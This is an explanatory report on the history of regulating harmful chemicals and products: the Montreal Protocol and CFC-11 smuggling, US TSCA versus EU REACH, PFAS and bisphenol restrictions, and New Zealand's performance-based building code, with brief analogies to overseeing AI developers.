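Because the chemicals were so simple, production could easily have moved from countries with a cap to countries without one, and the cap would then have done little. The Protocol therefore restricted trade with countries outside it. Parties had to stop importing the listed chemicals from non-parties in 1990 and later stopped importing products that contained them, such as refrigerators. From 1993 they could no longer subtract exports to non-parties from their own consumption. If the 200 tonnes in the example went to a non-party,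 the country's total would rise from 1,200 to 1,400 weighted tonnes, and the country would have to make deeper cuts at home.

Poorer countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled substances per person a year could delay each step by ten years and increase their use in the meantime. China and India still refused to join, because they did not want to pay for a problem that richer countries had caused. In 1990 the parties set up the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra cost of switching, such as the new equipment a factory needs to make refrigerators without CFCs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

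Countries still argue about the fund. In 2026 the Protocol's technical panel estimated that poorer countries would need between $1.28 billion and $1.76 billion for 2027 to 2029. Australia and the United States replied that the previous round had far exceeded what these countries needed. In November the parties settled on $695 million. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that administers the treaties, $360 million of this is new money and $335 million is left over from earlier years. The size of the leftover sum lends some support to the donors' complaint.

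The parties can tighten the schedule for a chemical already on the list through an adjustment, which binds every party automatically, even without a vote in its parliament. If they fail to reach consensus, they can adopt an adjustment by a two-thirds majority. Adding new chemicals requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Within five years, the parties had turned a 50% cut in CFCs into a complete phase-out, mostly through adjustments.

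The Protocol also has exemptions. From 1996 the parties could allow a richer country to keep making CFCs for a use that was necessary for health or safety, or critical to society, if no feasible alternative existed. They reviewed the requests every year, and most of the exempted CFCs went into asthma inhalers. When the United States withdrew the most common CFC inhalers at the end of 2008, the replacements were still under patent. The average amount that privately insured patients paid for an inhaler rose from about $14 in 2004 to $25 just after the change, though patients used inhalers only slightly less. Patients clearly lost some benefit, but the loss was small compared with the cancers that the phase-out prevented.

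### What has happened to the ozone layer

By November 2026 countries had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The chemicals already in the air disappear much more slowly. Their level in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000 and has since fallen about a third of the way back to its level before the ozone hole appeared.

If current policies continue, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* takes these dates from the UN's 2022 scientific assessment. The next assessment may change them. Its full report is due at the end of 2026, according to *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), a page from NOAA, the US weather and oceans agency.

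A single year is weak evidence about this trend. At its worst, the 2025 hole had an ozone deficit of 36.7 million tonnes, over a quarter below the average for 1990 to 2010, and WMO (2026) ranked it among the five weakest holes since 1992. But the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) attributes its size to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of wind that traps cold air over Antarctica. The same weather would have produced a hole about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if chlorine and bromine had been at their 2000 levels.

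In 2009, Paul Newman and colleagues simulated a world without controls and found that two-thirds of the ozone layer would be gone by 2065. The EPA estimates that the Protocol will prevent 443 million cases of skin cancer and 2.3 million deaths from it among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. CFCs also trap heat, and according to the 2022 assessment, the Protocol will avoid 0.5 to 1°C of warming by the middle of the century.

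These figures compare the real world with one in which use grows by about 3% a year without limit, which the assessment called an extreme scenario, according to NOAA. Without the treaty, some countries would surely have acted alone once the ozone hole appeared, and rising skin cancer would have pushed others to follow. The treaty's true benefit is therefore probably smaller than these figures, but it would still be very large, because every year of delay would have added gases to the atmosphere that last half a century or more.

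Some of the remaining damage comes from emissions the cap does not cover. CFCs still leak from foam in old buildings and refrigerators because the cap limits only production. It also excludes feedstocks, the ozone-depleting chemicals that factories convert into other products, such as plastics and newer refrigerants. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) explain that governments exempted feedstocks because they assumed that only 0.5% would escape and that production would fall. Emissions have turned out much higher. According to *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022), ending feedstock emissions could bring forward the recovery of chlorine levels outside the polar regions by almost four years. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) warns that feedstock emissions and space debris together could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade.

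### The CFC-11 violation

Smuggling began almost as soon as richer countries stopped production. Poorer countries could still legally make CFCs, and in the mid-1990s traders brought thousands of tonnes a year into the United States, often labelled as recycled gas. In 1997 the parties responded by requiring every country to license its imports and exports.

A more serious breach came to light in 2018. By then no country should have been making CFC-11 for sale, and reported production had been close to zero for years. Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues measured the gas at remote stations around the world and found that since 2012 its concentration had been falling only half as fast as before. Leaks from old foam could not explain this. The team calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, and concluded that somebody was probably making new CFC-11. The pattern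 of the measurements suggested that the increase came from eastern Asia.

The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, contacted Chinese makers of insulating foam, and 18 companies in ten provinces admitted using CFC-11. It was cheaper than the legal alternative, which the Protocol was making scarcer. Matthew Rigby and colleagues used data from stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma, which detect spikes of pollution when the wind blows from the mainland. They ran weather models backwards to find where the air behind each spike had come from. In 2019 they reported that annual CFC-11 emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes, mainly in Shandong and Hebei. This accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global increase. They could not locate the rest, because much of the world had no station close enough to detect emissions.

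China inspected its foam makers and shut down illegal production. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, more than the earlier rise, and emissions from eastern China returned to their old level.

The episode supports both the Protocol's defenders and its critics. Outsiders discovered the cheating by sampling the air, without access to any factory, and it stopped within about a year of publication. But it had probably been going on for five or six years by then, and the treaty's own reporting system had missed it. Detection also depended on the gas spreading around the world and having no natural source, so the same method could not find a secretly trained AI model.

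The parties have not filled the gaps in the monitoring network since. There is a similar mismatch between countries' reports and measurements for another gas, HFC-23. In November 2026 the parties encouraged governments to share their measurements voluntarily, but could not agree on how to run new monitoring stations or on further steps against illegal trade. They have become somewhat tougher on open non-compliance. In 2025 they suspended a country's trading rights for the first time, barring North Korea from trading in HCFCs, a later group of refrigerants.

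### Why it worked

Writers on the Protocol mostly agree that it succeeded but disagree about why. Some stress that a few chemical firms made nearly all the world's CFCs, with the American company DuPont alone making about a quarter. Governments could count the output of a few dozen plants much more easily than inspect hundreds of millions of refrigerators. Nitrous oxide also destroys ozone, but much of it comes from fertilised soil on farms all over the world. The Protocol still does not control it, and in July 2026 Lesotho withdrew a proposal to study it further.

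A more cynical explanation is that DuPont acted in its own interest. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in 1997 that the company came to see regulation as an opportunity, because CFCs were a cheap commodity with thin profits and it was well placed to sell more expensive replacements. The dates support this only in part. DuPont opposed controls for over a decade and shelved its research on substitutes around 1980, when regulation looked unlikely. It accepted some international limits in 1986, a year before the treaty, but in early March 1988 it was still refusing to stop production. It reversed its position later that month, after a NASA-led panel found that ozone had also thinned over the populated northern hemisphere. Self-interest is therefore a better explanation for why DuPont did not fight the phase-out after 1988 than for how the treaty came about.

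The science was also less settled in 1987 than people now remember. In 1984 the US National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of eventual ozone loss to 2–4%, from about 16% five years earlier. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the delegates deliberately left the Antarctic hole out of their discussions because nobody had proved its cause. Research flights that tied it to chlorine were still under way when they signed. So governments agreed to halve CFCs based on a disputed theory, though the hole must have been on their minds. Firm evidence came later and helped turn the 50% cut into a phase-out.

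Substitutes matter more, but not all of them existed before the treaty. Spray makers had them in 1978, while refrigerator and car makers still had no commercial replacement in 1987. Chemical companies invested in one because the treaty guaranteed them a market. Governments needed a reasonable expectation that substitutes would come. Substitutes for the pesticide methyl bromide were slow to arrive. The same treaty covered it, with the same trade rules and fund, but American strawberry and tomato growers had no equally cheap way to clear pests from soil. In 2005, when richer countries were supposed to stop using it, the United States obtained exemptions for more than a third of its 1991 level. Treating traded goods with methyl bromide to stop pests crossing borders is still exempt.

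The economist Scott Barrett gives more credit to the treaty's design, particularly the trade limits, which made it costly to stay outside once most large economies had joined. This helps explain why participation became universal, but it explains less about why the United States led the negotiations. The EPA estimated in 1988 that the original Protocol would cost the country $21 billion and bring benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. It put the benefits of acting alone at over $1.3 trillion. On these estimates, the United States had good reason to cut CFCs whatever other countries did.

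The most convincing account combines these explanations in sequence. Large benefits and a concentrated industry made a first, limited agreement possible. The cap then created demand for substitutes, which made the next cut cheaper and turned the producers into supporters. Trade limits and the fund brought in countries that would otherwise have taken over production. Where substitutes were poor or the sources scattered, progress under the same treaty was slow or absent.

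### The trouble with the replacements

The first replacements were hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs). They mostly break down before they reach the stratosphere, so they do much less damage than CFCs, but they still contain chlorine. Richer countries largely phased them out by 2020, and poorer ones must do so by 2030, apart from a small allowance for servicing old equipment. Manufacturers then moved to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine and do not deplete ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. A tonne of HFC-134a, the usual choice for car air conditioners, warms the climate about 1,400 times as much as a tonne of carbon dioxide over a century. Regulators of other chemicals face the same problem when a manufacturer replaces a restricted substance with a closely related one.

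The switch still helped the climate, because CFCs trap even more heat. But by 2016 HFC use was growing by 10% to 15% a year, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). That October, the parties met in Kigali, Rwanda, and added HFCs to the Protocol, even though it was an ozone treaty and HFCs do not deplete ozone. They kept the formula of production plus imports minus exports, but weighted each gas by its global-warming potential instead of its ozone-depleting potential.

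This time the cap stays above zero. Richer countries must cut HFCs by 85% by 2036. Most poorer countries, including China, must cut them by 80% by 2045, and a second group that includes India and the Gulf states must cut them by 85% by 2047. The remainder allows for uses without good substitutes, such as some fire-fighting systems. Firms again choose where to cut, and have an incentive to replace the gases that warm the climate most, because each tonne of those uses up more of the allowance.

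World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. The Secretariat projects that the Kigali Amendment will avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. The amendment needed ratification because it added new chemicals, and ten years after the Kigali meeting, 175 of the Protocol's 198 parties had ratified it. Many companies are now adopting another family of refrigerants, HFOs, which warm the climate very little. Some HFOs break down in the air into trifluoroacetic acid, which builds up in water and which no natural process removes quickly. Scientists and regulators disagree about how much harm it will do.

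## Chemical registration since 1976: the United States and the European Union compared

The Montreal Protocol covers about 100 chemicals, and scientists had a good idea of what they damage before countries phased them out. Companies sell tens of thousands of others. Nobody had tested most of these for safety when governments began to regulate industrial chemicals in the 1970s, so lawmakers had to decide whether producers should show that a chemical is safe or regulators should show that it is dangerous. The choice matters most when there is no evidence either way, because whoever has the burden of proof then loses.

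The US Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976 put the burden of proof on the regulator, the EPA. In 2006, the European Union moved much of that burden to producers with the REACH regulation (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals). But a European regulator who wants to ban a chemical outright still has to justify the ban.

### The American law of 1976

About 62,000 chemicals were already on the market when the EPA began its reviews in 1979, and all of them could stay. To restrict one, the EPA had to show that it posed an "unreasonable risk", which meant weighing the harm against the chemical's usefulness and the cost of the rule. The EPA then had to choose the least burdensome remedy that would deal with the risk.

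The EPA could order companies to test a chemical only after showing that the chemical might be dangerous or that large amounts were reaching people or the environment. Each order also needed its own regulation. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, estimated in 2013 that such a regulation could take three to five years to finish, and the companies' tests another two to two and a half years. According to GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2006), the EPA had required tests on fewer than 200 of the original 62,000 chemicals. By GAO's count in 1994, the EPA had controlled only nine chemicals in the law's first 18 years.

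New chemicals received more attention. A company had to send the EPA a notice at least 90 days before starting production, describing the chemical's expected uses, volume and exposure as far as it knew them. If the EPA did nothing within the review period, the company could begin production. The law set no minimum of safety data, and companies had little reason to volunteer any, since a bad result could only cause them trouble. The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, reports that 67% of notices contained no test data and 85% contained no health data.

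The EPA made up for missing test data with computer models that predict a chemical's toxicity from its structure and from tests on similar molecules. GAO found in 2005 that the models were not always accurate, particularly about general health effects, though the EPA considered them useful for screening and its officials said they tend to err on the side of caution. The reviews led the EPA to take action to reduce the risks of about 3,500 of the first 32,000 new chemicals. But a company with a safer substitute had to submit it for review, while the older chemical it would replace needed no review.

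### Asbestos in court

Asbestos was a major test of the law because nobody seriously disputed the danger. Its fibres cause lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs. In July 1989, after ten years of work, the EPA issued a staged ban on most products containing asbestos. It estimated that the ban would save 148 to 202 lives by 2000 and cost $450 million to $800 million.

Manufacturers sued, and in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991) the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit struck down most of the EPA's asbestos ban. The judges accepted that asbestos is dangerous but objected that the EPA had compared a total ban with doing nothing. They said the law required the agency to consider milder remedies first, such as warning labels or exposure limits, and to show why each would not be enough. They also found that the EPA had paid too little attention to the dangers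 of substitutes, including the risk that cars with asbestos-free brakes would stop less well.

The court also looked at each product separately. The whole ban cost roughly $2 million to $5 million for each life saved, but banning asbestos pipe would save three lives for $128 million to $227 million, or up to $76 million each. The court's criticism of the pipe ban was fair. However, the EPA's figures understated the ban's benefits by leaving out lives saved after 2000, an omission the court also criticized, even though asbestos diseases often take decades to appear.

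The parts of the asbestos ban that survived the ruling mainly covered new uses and a few products that companies had already stopped making. Rothschild (2024) writes that the law was long considered a dead letter after this, and that the EPA never again tried to use its original powers to ban an existing chemical. The agency had been unable to ban asbestos after a decade of preparation, so it had little hope of banning a chemical whose harm was less certain.

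Losing the ban made less difference for asbestos itself than it might have, because American consumption had already fallen by more than 90% from its 1973 peak of about 800,000 tonnes when the EPA issued its rule. Sick workers had been suing manufacturers since the early 1970s, and workplace limits had become stricter. By the early 2020s the country used only a few hundred tonnes a year. The lawsuits worked because mesothelioma has few causes other than asbestos, whereas a worker with a common cancer can rarely show which chemical caused it.

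### What Congress changed in 2016

Congress rewrote the law in June 2016 with support from both parties. The EPA must now evaluate existing chemicals on a timetable, and it does not consider cost when judging whether a risk is unreasonable. It still considers cost when choosing a remedy, but the remedy no longer has to be the least burdensome one. The EPA can order tests without first showing a risk, and a company may not make a new chemical until the EPA has reached a finding on its safety. The law still does not require companies to submit results from a standard set of tests.

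These powers came with more work than the EPA could do on time. GAO found in 2023 that the EPA had met the first deadline for the initial ten chemicals, which was for deciding what to study, but had missed all but one of the later deadlines. The agency finished fewer than 10% of its new-chemical reviews within 90 days. By the end of 2024, more than eight years after the reform, it had issued final restrictions on five of the first ten chemicals.

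One of these was chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos that American companies still imported. The rule of March 2024 banned its remaining uses, including in brakes, gaskets and the equipment that some plants use to make chlorine. Some of these plants have up to 12 years to convert. The EU had banned chrysotile from 2005, with an exception for some chlorine plants.

Chemical industry associations challenged the American rule as too strict, while a union and health groups challenged it as too weak. On 19 November 2026 the Fifth Circuit dismissed all their petitions in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA* (2026). It held that none of the challengers had properly shown that the rule harmed them or their members, so it did not consider whether the rule was lawful. Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, notes that this is the first asbestos ban under the law to survive a challenge on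 appeal, and that asbestos already in buildings remains unregulated.

The court might well have struck down the ban if it had examined it. Two months earlier, another panel of the same court had struck down the EPA's 2024 restrictions on methylene chloride, a solvent that killed at least 85 people in the United States between 1980 and 2018, many of them workers stripping paint. The panel found errors of law and a lack of "substantial evidence", according to *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners' Petition for Review* (Bergeson, 2026). *The East Fork Decision* (Bergeson, 2026) describes that test as stricter than the one for most federal regulations. Courts also overturn rules for being too weak. In May 2026 the Ninth Circuit told the EPA to tighten its limits on a flame retardant, decaBDE, or justify them better, according to *Court orders EPA to redo Biden-era flame retardant rule*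 (Borst, 2026). The reform made a ban legally easier, but the EPA still has to produce the evidence and defend its rules against claims that they are too strict or too weak.

A proposed rule would also let the EPA leave some uses and exposures out of its chemical evaluations, according to Latham & Watkins' *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition* (2026). The Biden administration had required the agency to assess each chemical as a whole.

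### REACH, step by step

Europe used to have the same problem. The more than 100,000 substances on its market in September 1981 needed no tests, while any newer substance needed some testing once a company sold ten kilograms a year. Authorities chose 141 of the old substances for assessment and worked through them slowly. REACH ended the separate treatment of old and new substances.

The first step is registration. A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must send a dossier to the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) in Helsinki. Without a registration it may not sell the substance, a principle known as "no data, no market". The amount of data required rises with the tonnage:

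| Tonnes a year per company | Main information added at this level |
|---|---|
| 1 | Physical properties; skin irritation and allergy; mutations in bacteria; short-term harm to water fleas and algae |
| 10 | A 28-day animal study; screening for harm to reproduction; short-term harm to fish; a report on how to use the substance safely |
| 100 | A 90-day animal study; harm to developing embryos; long-term harm to aquatic life |
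| 1,000 | Fuller studies of reproduction and development; cancer studies in some cases |

Tonnage is a rough substitute for exposure. A thousand tonnes of a chemical that never leaves a sealed factory may harm fewer people than five tonnes in face cream, but regulators can check tonnage in company records. REACH also exempts some materials from registration, notably polymers, the long-chain molecules that make up plastics.

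Companies making the same substance share their data, which spreads the cost and avoids repeating animal tests. They can also use results from a similar chemical if they can justify the comparison. Producers of existing substances had until 2010, 2013 or 2018 to register, and the earliest deadline applied to the largest volumes and some of the most hazardous substances. By the last deadline, nearly 90,000 registrations covered 21,551 substances.

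In the next stage, evaluation, ECHA checks that each dossier is complete, examines a sample in detail and can order further tests. National authorities investigate substances that worry them.

Authorisation goes furthest in reversing the burden of proof. ECHA's list of "substances of very high concern", such as those that cause cancer or build up in the body, has about 250 entries. The European Commission has moved 59 of them to a second list, and companies need a permit to use a substance on that list after a set date. To get one, a company must show either that it controls the risk adequately, or that the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists.

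Restriction, the last route, puts the burden of proof back on the authorities. ECHA or a member state must show that a substance poses an unacceptable risk. Two expert committees then assess the science and the economics before the Commission proposes a limit or a ban. The EU adopted roughly 20 new restrictions in REACH's first decade.

### DEHP from registration to restriction

DEHP is an oily liquid that makes vinyl flexible, and manufacturers use it in flooring, cables and imitation leather. It can leak out of the plastic, and in animals it harms the development of male reproductive organs. Producers registered it in 2010 and had to submit the fullest set of data because they made far more than 1,000 tonnes a year. Evaluation added little because authorities had already assessed it under the old law.

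ECHA put DEHP on its list of substances of very high concern in 2008. The Commission then required authorisation, so from February 2015 companies in the EU needed a permit to use it. Some applied, and in 2016 the Commission granted permits to firms that recycle old vinyl. Many other companies had already switched to different softeners.

But authorisation covers only use inside the EU. A European factory needed a permit to make vinyl flooring with DEHP, while a shop could import the same flooring from Asia without one. In 2011, Denmark proposed restricting products containing DEHP or any of three related softeners. ECHA's committees rejected the proposal the next year, partly because exposure was already falling. ECHA and Denmark tried again in 2016 with more evidence, and the EU adopted the restriction in December 2018. It took effect in July 2020, almost 12 years after the first listing.

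### A voluntary phase-out: PFOA

PFAS are a large family of synthetic chemicals with very strong carbon-fluorine bonds. They repel water and grease, withstand heat, and break down so slowly that people call them "forever chemicals". Manufacturers used one of them, PFOA, to make non-stick coatings. By the early 2000s scientists had found it in the blood of nearly everyone they tested in the United States.

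In January 2006 the EPA invited eight large companies, including DuPont and 3M, to join its PFOA Stewardship Program. They promised to cut their emissions of PFOA and related chemicals, and the amounts in their products, by 95% from 2000 levels by 2010, and to work towards eliminating both by 2015. All eight reported that they had met the goals. Under the rules of the time, a ban would probably have taken longer and might have failed in court.

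The average level of PFOA in Americans' blood fell by about 70% between 1999 and 2018. The programme explains only part of this fall, because 3M had started to leave the business in 2000. The companies also had strong reasons to cooperate. DuPont had just agreed to pay $16.5 million to settle claims that it had withheld information about PFOA's risks, residents near one of its plants had sued over polluted drinking water, and the companies had replacements ready. The promises bound only those companies, so importers could keep bringing in products treated with related chemicals until the EPA restricted many of these in 2020.

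DuPont replaced PFOA with another PFAS, GenX. The EPA allowed production in 2009 on condition that the company capture 99% of releases from the new process. In 2016 researchers reported GenX in North Carolina's Cape Fear River, which supplies drinking water to Wilmington. GenX leaves the body faster than PFOA and is probably less harmful at the same dose. In 2024 the EPA set drinking water limits of 10 parts per trillion for GenX and 4 for PFOA, but in 2025 it said it would withdraw the GenX limit. The programme therefore reduced the harm from PFOA but also led to a second persistent chemical in people's water.

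Someone also has to clean up the PFOA already in soil and water. In 2024 the EPA listed PFOA and PFOS, a related chemical, as hazardous under the law that makes polluters pay to clean up contaminated sites, and in 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the listing. Beveridge & Diamond's *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA Rule Designating PFOA and PFOS* explains that this law does not require certainty of harm, although the court said the risk must be "serious and real, not hypothesized".

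### Regrettable substitution

Regulators call it regrettable substitution when a company replaces a restricted chemical with another that also turns out to be harmful. Bisphenol A (BPA) is the best-known case. Shops print receipts on thermal paper, which darkens when heated, and manufacturers used BPA to develop the colour. BPA mimics the hormone oestrogen, and cashiers absorb it through their skin. France proposed a restriction in 2014, and from January 2020 the EU limited BPA in thermal paper to 0.02% by weight.

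Many manufacturers switched from BPA to bisphenol S (BPS), which differs only in the link between the molecule's two rings. ECHA's surveys found that sales of thermal paper containing BPS roughly doubled between 2018 and 2019, as companies prepared for the limit on BPA. By then, laboratory studies had found that BPS also mimics oestrogen, often about as strongly as BPA. The EU added BPS to its list of substances of very high concern in January 2023.

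Such substitutions are predictable. Manufacturers want a replacement that works in the same machines, so they look for a similar molecule, which often has similar effects on the body. Regulators also tend to restrict the chemical they know most about, so similar chemicals can look safer simply because nobody has studied them. If the EU had required equally good data on both chemicals before it restricted BPA, manufacturers would have had less reason to choose BPS.

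Another solution is to restrict related chemicals together. In December 2024 the EU banned BPA in most packaging and other materials that touch food, and it extended the ban to other bisphenols with the same officially recognised hazards. The ban may still not cover a bisphenol that nobody has yet classified as hazardous.

### The European proposal on PFAS

The PFAS family is far larger. About 10,000 exist, and companies make or use more than 1,400 of them, according to the European Court of Auditors, which checks EU policies and spending. In *The EU approach to PFAS (“forever chemicals”)* (2026), the auditors concluded that "no data, no market" has largely remained theoretical for PFAS, because the law has not produced enough information to judge most of them. Restricting one PFAS takes five years on average, and companies often replace it with another. If the EU restricted them in successive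 groups of 20, with each group taking five years, restricting 1,400 would take 350 years.

Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden therefore proposed in January 2023 to restrict nearly all PFAS at once. They defined PFAS by structure, as substances with at least one carbon atom of a certain fully fluorinated kind, with a few exceptions, so a company could not avoid the restriction by inventing a new PFAS. Most uses would end 18 months after the restriction entered into force, and uses without good alternatives could continue for a further 5 or 12 years.

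Supporters argue that persistence alone justifies treating PFAS as a group. A chemical that hardly breaks down builds up in the environment for as long as anyone releases it, and it is hard to remove if it later proves harmful. PFAS may already cause healthcare costs of €52 billion to €84 billion a year in Europe, according to an estimate cited by Huppe (2026) in *EU failing to protect consumers from ‘forever chemicals’*. A ban would reduce these costs only slowly, since the PFAS already in soil and water would remain.

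Manufacturers reply that PFAS are too varied for one rule. Some fluorinated plastics have molecules too large to enter cells easily, and makers of computer chips and medical implants have few substitutes for them. Supporters of the ban answer that factories making these plastics have often released smaller PFAS, such as PFOA. Both points are reasonable. In November 2024, ECHA and the five countries said they were considering letting some industries keep using PFAS under conditions such as tight control of emissions. That would replace part of the ban with something closer to a performance standard.

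Covering everything at once has made the process slow. Companies and others sent in more than 5,600 comments on the first draft. ECHA's economic committee adopted its final opinion on 19 November 2026, almost five and a half years after the formal start in July 2021, according to Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction*. The committee supports a broad restriction with exceptions. Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026) reports that the legislation is due in early 2027, and member states will still have to vote on it. The European Court of Auditors found that the EU has started no other new PFAS restriction under REACH in the meantime. Some countries have acted on their own, including France, which has banned PFAS in cosmetics, ski wax and most clothing since January 2026.

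Regulators have restricted smaller groups of PFAS faster under other laws. In 2026 the EU added a whole series of PFAS, the long-chain PFCAs with 9 to 21 carbon atoms, to its list of persistent organic pollutants, as Générations Futures' *PFAS* (2026) reports. Restricting such a group is easier to defend because its members behave alike, but it leaves thousands of other PFAS available as replacements.

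### What a dossier is worth

REACH produced more information than the American law did in its first 40 years. ECHA publishes much of what companies submit, so doctors, campaigners, buyers and foreign regulators can also use it. Employers learn how to handle a chemical. Some companies drop a substance when they see what a full set of tests would cost or reveal.

Much of the information is poor, however. In 2018 ECHA examined 286 dossiers in detail and found important safety information missing from 211 of them, or 74%. It chose dossiers that looked weak, so the share among all dossiers is probably lower. A common fault was a badly justified comparison with another chemical. Despite the principle of "no data, no market", companies could usually keep selling while they filled the gaps, which took years in some cases. The EU has since raised the minimum share of dossiers that ECHA must check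 from 5% to 20%.

The benefits are much harder to measure than the costs. Before the EU adopted REACH, the Commission estimated that it would cost industry €2.8 billion to €5.2 billion, and suggested that it could bring health benefits of €50 billion over 30 years. The second figure was an illustration, based on the assumption that REACH would prevent a tenth of the disease caused by chemicals. Evidence for individual restrictions is somewhat better. ECHA put the health benefits of the restrictions proposed between 2016 and 2020 at over €2.1 billion a year, about four times their cost, although these were forecasts by ECHA and its fellow regulators.

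ECHA does not approve a substance by registering it, just as requiring an AI developer to report test results would not make its model safe. Even if a dossier is complete and accurate, authorities still have to act on it and check that companies obey the rules. DEHP was registered in 2010, but European shops could legally sell imported vinyl flooring containing it for another ten years. According to the European Court of Auditors, a third of EU countries made no targeted checks for compliance with existing PFAS restrictions between 2020 and 2025.

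## Performance standards since the 1990s: leaking buildings and diesel emissions

REACH makes companies report what a chemical does, but authorities mostly decide afterwards how much harm to accept. A performance standard sets the required result in advance. In the early 1990s New Zealand adopted performance standards for house building, and tens of thousands of homes later leaked and rotted. American limits on car exhaust made new cars far cleaner, but Volkswagen evaded them for nearly seven years.

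### Why governments preferred them

The main argument for performance standards is that they lower the cost of compliance. Suppose two factories must each halve the solvent fumes they release. A filter would cost $2 million at either factory, but one of them could achieve the same cut by switching to water-based paint for $500,000. A rule that requires filters costs the two firms $4 million, while a standard that requires only the cut costs them $2.5 million. The standard also gives engineers a reason to invent something cheaper than either method.

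American presidents of both parties accepted this argument. Bill Clinton told federal agencies to set performance objectives where feasible, officials under George W. Bush called performance standards "generally superior", and Barack Obama renewed the preference in 2011. There was much less evidence for performance standards than this support suggested. Bennear and Coglianese wrote in *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards*, published in The Regulatory Review, that they knew of no systematic study comparing a uniform performance standard with a rule prescribing the method for the same problem.

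### New Zealand's building code

In 1986 a review of New Zealand's building controls found that they imposed high costs and left builders little room to use cheaper methods. The Building Act of 1991 replaced the controls with a national code of goals, which came into force in January 1993. Builders could follow an officially approved method or propose an "alternative solution". To get consent for an alternative, they had to use tests, expert advice or comparison with approved methods to show that it met the code. Layton, in *Regulating the Building Industry*, traces the reform's origins to the late 1970s and notes that Britain, Japan and Australia made similar changes at around the same time.

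The Act also let private certifiers compete with local councils to check building work. Councils had to accept the certifiers' certificates, and the Act did not require inspections during construction. *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (May, 2004) describes a race to the bottom, in which developers could build where the council was lenient and then choose between the council and a private certifier. Many certifiers had little training, and neither they nor the councils could judge how well an unfamiliar type of wall would perform.

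Meanwhile, buyers came to favour Mediterranean-style houses with balconies, no eaves and smooth walls of fibre cement, stucco or plaster-coated polystyrene. Eaves keep much of the rain off a wall, and without them the wall depends on good seals at every joint. Builders often fixed the cladding straight onto the timber frame, with no cavity to drain water. From 1995 they could build the frame from untreated pine, which rots quickly when it stays wet. New Zealand's heavy rain often comes with strong wind, which drove water through cracks in the cladding and into the wood.

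Many houses could probably have survived any one of these changes. Zuccollo and Hensen (2012) point out in *Weathertight buildings* that people made the decisions about design and timber separately and for different reasons. Hardly anyone foresaw the combined effect of the changes.

One of the code's clauses required roofs and outer walls to keep out water that could cause dampness or damage, so Bennear and Coglianese are wrong to blame the code for having no weatherproofing requirement. Its weakness was that it gave inspectors no good way to tell whether a new kind of wall would stay dry for decades. According to May, the 2002 Hunn report, an official inquiry, found too little detail in the moisture requirements and no approved methods for dealing with weathertightness.

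### What the leaks cost

In 2009 the accountancy firm PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated for the government that between 22,000 and 89,000 homes had the problem. Its central estimate was 42,000 homes and a total cost of NZ$11.3 billion in 2008 prices, or about $270,000 per home. Easton (2010) calculates in *Regulatory Lessons from the Leaky Home Experience* that the total was 6% of the country's annual output. An expert panel argued for 89,000 homes and almost $23 billion, but officials thought this was probably too high, according to Building Today's *Weathertightness*.

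Layton objects to treating the $11.3 billion as the cost of the reform. After converting it to 1991 prices, discounting later repairs and making other adjustments, he arrives at a net cost of about $1.4 billion. A productivity gain of 1.8% a year would have offset this, so Zuccollo and Hensen consider it unproven that the reform did more harm than good. They are right that the repair bill alone does not settle the question, but they do not show that the gain occurred. The original estimate also covered only repairs and transaction costs, not illness from damp and mould.

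The old rules might not have prevented the leaks either. Similar cladding failed in Vancouver and parts of the United States, where building codes were more prescriptive. Vancouver suspended its use until the code was updated. May concludes that New Zealand would probably have had leaks under its old system too, but would have dealt with them before they became a crisis. The slow response is the most convincing criticism of the 1991 regime, because the symptoms appeared in the mid-1990s and Parliament did not replace the Act until 2004.

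By then many of the responsible builders had closed their companies. Under New Zealand law, a council that had negligently approved a house had to pay its own share of the damages and those of other liable parties who could not pay. The government later offered a compromise in which it and the council each paid a quarter of the repair costs if the owner agreed not to sue them. Owners also have only ten years to sue after the faulty work, and some defects take longer to appear. *Weathertightness, Economic Loss, Equity and Remedies* (Mosley, 2025) describes a complex of 61 townhouses in Auckland, built around 2000, whose defects came to light in 2024. The price of a unit fell from a peak of $850,000 to about $420,000.

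The Building Act of 2004 kept the performance-based approach but made it more conservative, as Mumford (2010) explains in *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation*. Councils had to obtain accreditation for their building control work. Private certifiers could apply too, but had to show how they would protect consumers. Layton found that none had registered by 2011. New approved methods brought back treated timber for most framing and required drainage cavities behind riskier types of cladding.

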